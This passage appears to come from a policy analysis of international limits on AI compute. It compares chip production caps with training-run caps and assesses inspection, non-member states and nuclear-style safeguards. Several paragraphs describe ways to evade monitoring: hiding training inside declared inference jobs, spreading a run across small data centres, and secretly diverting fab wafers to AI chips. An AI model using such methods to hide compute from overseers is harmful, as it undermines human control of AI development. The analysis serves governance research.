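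If China stayed out, a world production cap would bind only the other producers. China's share of the world's chips would grow each year, giving the others more and more reason to leave. A run cap would not bind Chinese developers either, but its members might keep to it for longer because they would give up only their largest training runs and could keep adding chips for other work. They could also watch for very large Chinese data centres and might have time to respond before a run finished.

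If there were many independent chip supply chains, governments would first have to agree on how to divide world output. Each producer would want a quota and might exceed it, as OPEC's members often have. The agreement would also lose its control over equipment, because chains that didn't depend on today's firms would have their own suppliers of lithography machines. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns of "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with weak rules, as tax havens attract money. He proposes that other countries refuse to sell them advanced chips. This would fail if a haven could make its own chips or buy them from another country outside the agreement.

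If fabs stayed concentrated while cloud companies multiplied, customer checks would be the first part of a run cap to fail, because they work only if nearly every company takes part. Chip designers could make up for some of this by selling only to data centres that accepted inspection. Belfield proposes an international version, in which a country could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency had found that it followed agreed safety rules. He argues that buyers cannot easily avoid this condition by stockpiling, because chips soon become outdated. That is true for companies competing at the frontier, but old chips could still be used to exceed a fixed cap. A production cap would need much less adjustment, since the count at the factory doesn't depend on who buys the chips.

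If chipmaking and cloud provision both spread, a production cap would depend on each government keeping its promise. A run cap would lose the help of cloud companies and chip designers, but governments could still regulate developers at home and look for very large sites abroad. Although those tools are weak against a determined state, they do not depend on a small number of companies.

### What happens to the count as chains multiply

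A simple calculation illustrates the strain on inspectors. Assume that in any year they fully account for each independent chain's output with probability 0.98, and that success with one chain has no bearing on success with another. Then

chance of accounting for every chain in a year = 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chains. The result is 0.94 for three chains and 0.74 for fifteen. Over ten years it falls to 0.55 for three chains and 0.05 for fifteen. The figure of 0.98 is only an example.

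The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, but dropping it could lower the chance of accounting for all fifteen chains in a year only slightly. That chance is 0.74 if failures are independent, 0.98 if they always happen together, and 0.70, the lowest possible, if no two ever happen in the same year (1 − 15 × 0.02).

In practice, failures would probably cluster, because the same inspectorate would visit every chain and a mistake in its method of estimating yields would affect them all. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a shared mistake, which would make inspectors lose track of all fifteen chains at once, and a further 1% chance that each chain fails for its own reasons. Inspectors would still account for any one chain with a probability of about 0.98, but for all fifteen with a probability of about 0.85.

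The assumption that 0.98 stays the same as chains multiply is harder to defend. An inspectorate with a fixed budget would have fewer people for each plant. If the probability fell to 0.95, the result for fifteen chains would be 0.46. Cheating might also spread, since a government that discovered its neighbour's hidden output would have a reason to hide some of its own.

The number of chips each failure hides matters too. Suppose the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents a year, divided equally among the chains, and each failure hides 5% of one chain's annual output. With three chains, a failure hides 167,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors can expect 0.06 failures a year. With fifteen, a failure hides 33,000, and they can expect 0.30 a year. Both cases average 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents a year, or 0.1% of output.

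Dispersal would therefore make a failure more likely without necessarily increasing the number of missing chips. A production cap could withstand an average loss of 0.1%. A party that obtained all the chips hidden in one failure could exceed a run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year if there were three chains, but not if there were fifteen. A little over 1,000 hidden chips would be enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, so any failure would be sufficient with either three or fifteen chains, and failures would be five times as frequent with fifteen. Dispersal would therefore weaken strict run caps the most. The advantage of small chains disappears if a party can collect hidden chips for several years or buy them from several countries.

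### The case for each limit

A run cap applies directly to the developers whose systems worry its supporters and leaves everyone else free to buy chips. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because almost nobody else can pay for the largest runs. A high cap can also still work when many chips are unaccounted for, and new methods may make monitored sites easier to check without the chip designers' help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which chips work in step, even when an operator hides it inside a declared inference job. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding that power readings alone could leave room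 for a great deal of hidden work, but it covers only synchronous training at sites where inspectors can install a meter.

The most serious objection to relying on a high cap is that a state could spread a run across sites too small to find. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Together they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 13 months at 30% utilisation. If dividing the run required 30% more computation, as Scher and Thiergart suppose for illustration, it would take about 17 months, and they think a state could easily afford the extra cost. To prevent this, governments would again have to track 100,000 chips, which is much harder when several countries make them.

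Inspectors might also discover a training run only after it had finished. They can seal a fab or destroy a chip whenever they find it, but a trained model is a file, and its owner could have copied it to other countries by then.

Supporters of production caps can reply that a fab is much harder to conceal than a data centre. It takes years to build, needs specialised machines and makes chips for years afterwards, so inspectors have many chances to find it. Chipmaking equipment would probably stay scarce even after production had spread, since few companies can make it. Governments would gain more time if they also retired existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that without those chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a dangerous system.

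A fab is hard to hide, but its output may not be. A government could declare a fab that makes phone processors and secretly run a few wafers of AI chips through it. One per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity, even on the low estimate of 240,000 wafers a year, is 2,400 wafers. At an illustrative 50 good processors per wafer, that makes 120,000 processors. If each had half the speed of an H100, together they could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, as much as 60,000 H100s. The government would still need memory and packaging, so inspectors of a dispersed industry should probably watch those stages more closely than the fabs. A run cap, unlike a production cap, would also apply to existing chips from the first day.

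### Falling compute requirements

Algorithmic progress strains both kinds of limit, but in different ways. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has historically, governments that wanted to keep the same systems out of reach would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ within four years. The number of H100-equivalents needed to exceed the cap in a year would fall from 107,000 to about 1,300. It would drop below 10,000, the cluster size that satellites can usually find, in a little over two years. A cap that starts out loose enough to enforce by satellite would therefore soon have to become a strict one.

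A production cap would be as easy to enforce as before but would achieve less. If governments froze the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, after a year of algorithmic progress its owners could train models that would previously have needed 60 million. To offset that progress, governments would have to cut the stock by two-thirds every year.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture, which most language models now use, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A future jump could leave governments little time to adjust a threshold. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up progress. Scher and colleagues argue that without their treaty's restrictions on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them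 would be undesirable even if it were possible.

Scher and Thiergart describe one reason for less concern, which they call the performance effect. Better algorithms help everyone, so the developers with the most computing power may keep the most capable systems. If governments worry mainly about the best systems at any given time, watching the largest owners of computing power may be enough. It would not be enough if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, which is the fear behind most proposals for a cap.

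### Countries outside the agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement can work without every state, but accepts that a pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk completely. It lists several ways in which states outside the agreement could undermine it, including hosting banned research for companies based in member countries, recruiting their researchers and improving algorithms until smaller clusters were enough.

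MIRI's proposed coalition would rely mainly on denying outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment while the chips they already had wore out or became obsolete. MIRI thinks that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The coalition would also offer members shared computing power and technical help, and restrict imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. Its ban on helping with prohibited research would apply to members' citizens wherever they went, which matters because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If a country still tried to build a dangerous system, the coalition could impose sanctions, then escalate to cyberattacks and to seizing or destroying hardware.

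Outsiders might still be able to rent chips in member countries. The treaty notes published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow this because inspectors would monitor those chips, but they suggest that members could ban it if necessary. In this respect, dispersed clouds would matter less than dispersed fabs, as long as the clouds were in member countries.

The argument is fairly strong if production relocates or if a Chinese supply chain is inside the agreement. It weakens quickly if a producer stays outside, because refusing to sell chips does little to a country that makes its own. Waiting for an outsider's chips to age is also a slow remedy. If the outsider lost a fifth of its computing power each year while algorithms improved threefold, its remaining chips would still become 2.4 times as useful for training each year. MIRI acknowledges that algorithmic progress outside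 the coalition could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects that to take many years for a country with little computing power. It also concedes that countries with very large numbers of chips must be members from early on.

Belfield thinks an international agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because Beijing objects to the chip controls and Western governments fear Chinese espionage. His regime would then depend on keeping chips from the country best placed to build its own supply chain. He judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency, which still seems right only for the most advanced chips. He also expects complaints that the system would divide the world into countries allowed a powerful technology and countries denied it, as critics say of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rich importers with no AI regulator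 of their own, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it most.

### What could replace the dominant firms

Nuclear safeguards show that governments can control a sensitive material that many countries hold. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and how inspectors regularly check these accounts by measuring material, comparing buildings with their plans and keeping sites under surveillance. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear ones, and open them to inspection. Inspectors also look for undeclared facilities. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000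 seals.

Chips could be tracked through similar accounts, but some differences from uranium would make this harder. Unlike uranium's usefulness for weapons, a chip's usefulness for AI triples each year. A chip that is switched off gives out no radiation for a sensor to detect. A small cluster is also harder to distinguish from ordinary business equipment than a uranium enrichment plant is from other factories.

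Another possible substitute is a supplier group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries restrict exports of nuclear and related equipment. Belfield notes that each of the civilian products it controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chipmaking have only one to three. He uses the comparison to argue that chips are easier to control, but it also suggests that export controls can still be useful when a product has a dozen makers. Such a group could coordinate sales of lithography machines and memory if several countries made them. However, it would need the new producer countries as members, and they would have the most to gain from selling to outsiders.

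Governments could also make the companies in a larger industry check each other. Belfield proposes a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held a chip, with the last recorded holder responsible if the chip disappears. Inspectors would audit a random selection of companies, so they would not have to count every chip. He thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If there were several supply chains and dozens of cloud providers, many more companies would have to report, but holders' responsibility for missing chips would still give each seller a reason to check its buyer. Random audits would work best against large diversions, because inspectors could easily miss a few servers.

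Limits enforced by inspecting data centres would depend least on who made the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine special verification hardware in the data centres with a separate, jointly trusted data centre for confidential checks, similar to the guarded cluster that Baker and colleagues proposed. The hardware could sit outside the chips, like the power meter, so inspectors could use it with Huawei's processors as well as Nvidia's. The scheme would be most useful for a run cap, but operators would have to let inspectors in, and it would not cover undeclared sites.

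All these substitutes would take time and raise political objections. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states did not agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and chipmakers and AI developers would have similar fears.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, draws a further lesson from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections could reassure each side but also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Each side had to make a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept, and they could not agree. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests. A run cap set at the level where satellites can still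 find the sites would be a similar compromise, because it would prohibit only what outsiders had a good chance of seeing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An AI agreement could also begin with a loose cap and tighten it as inspections improved, but if algorithms kept advancing at their present rate, governments would have only two or three years to do so.
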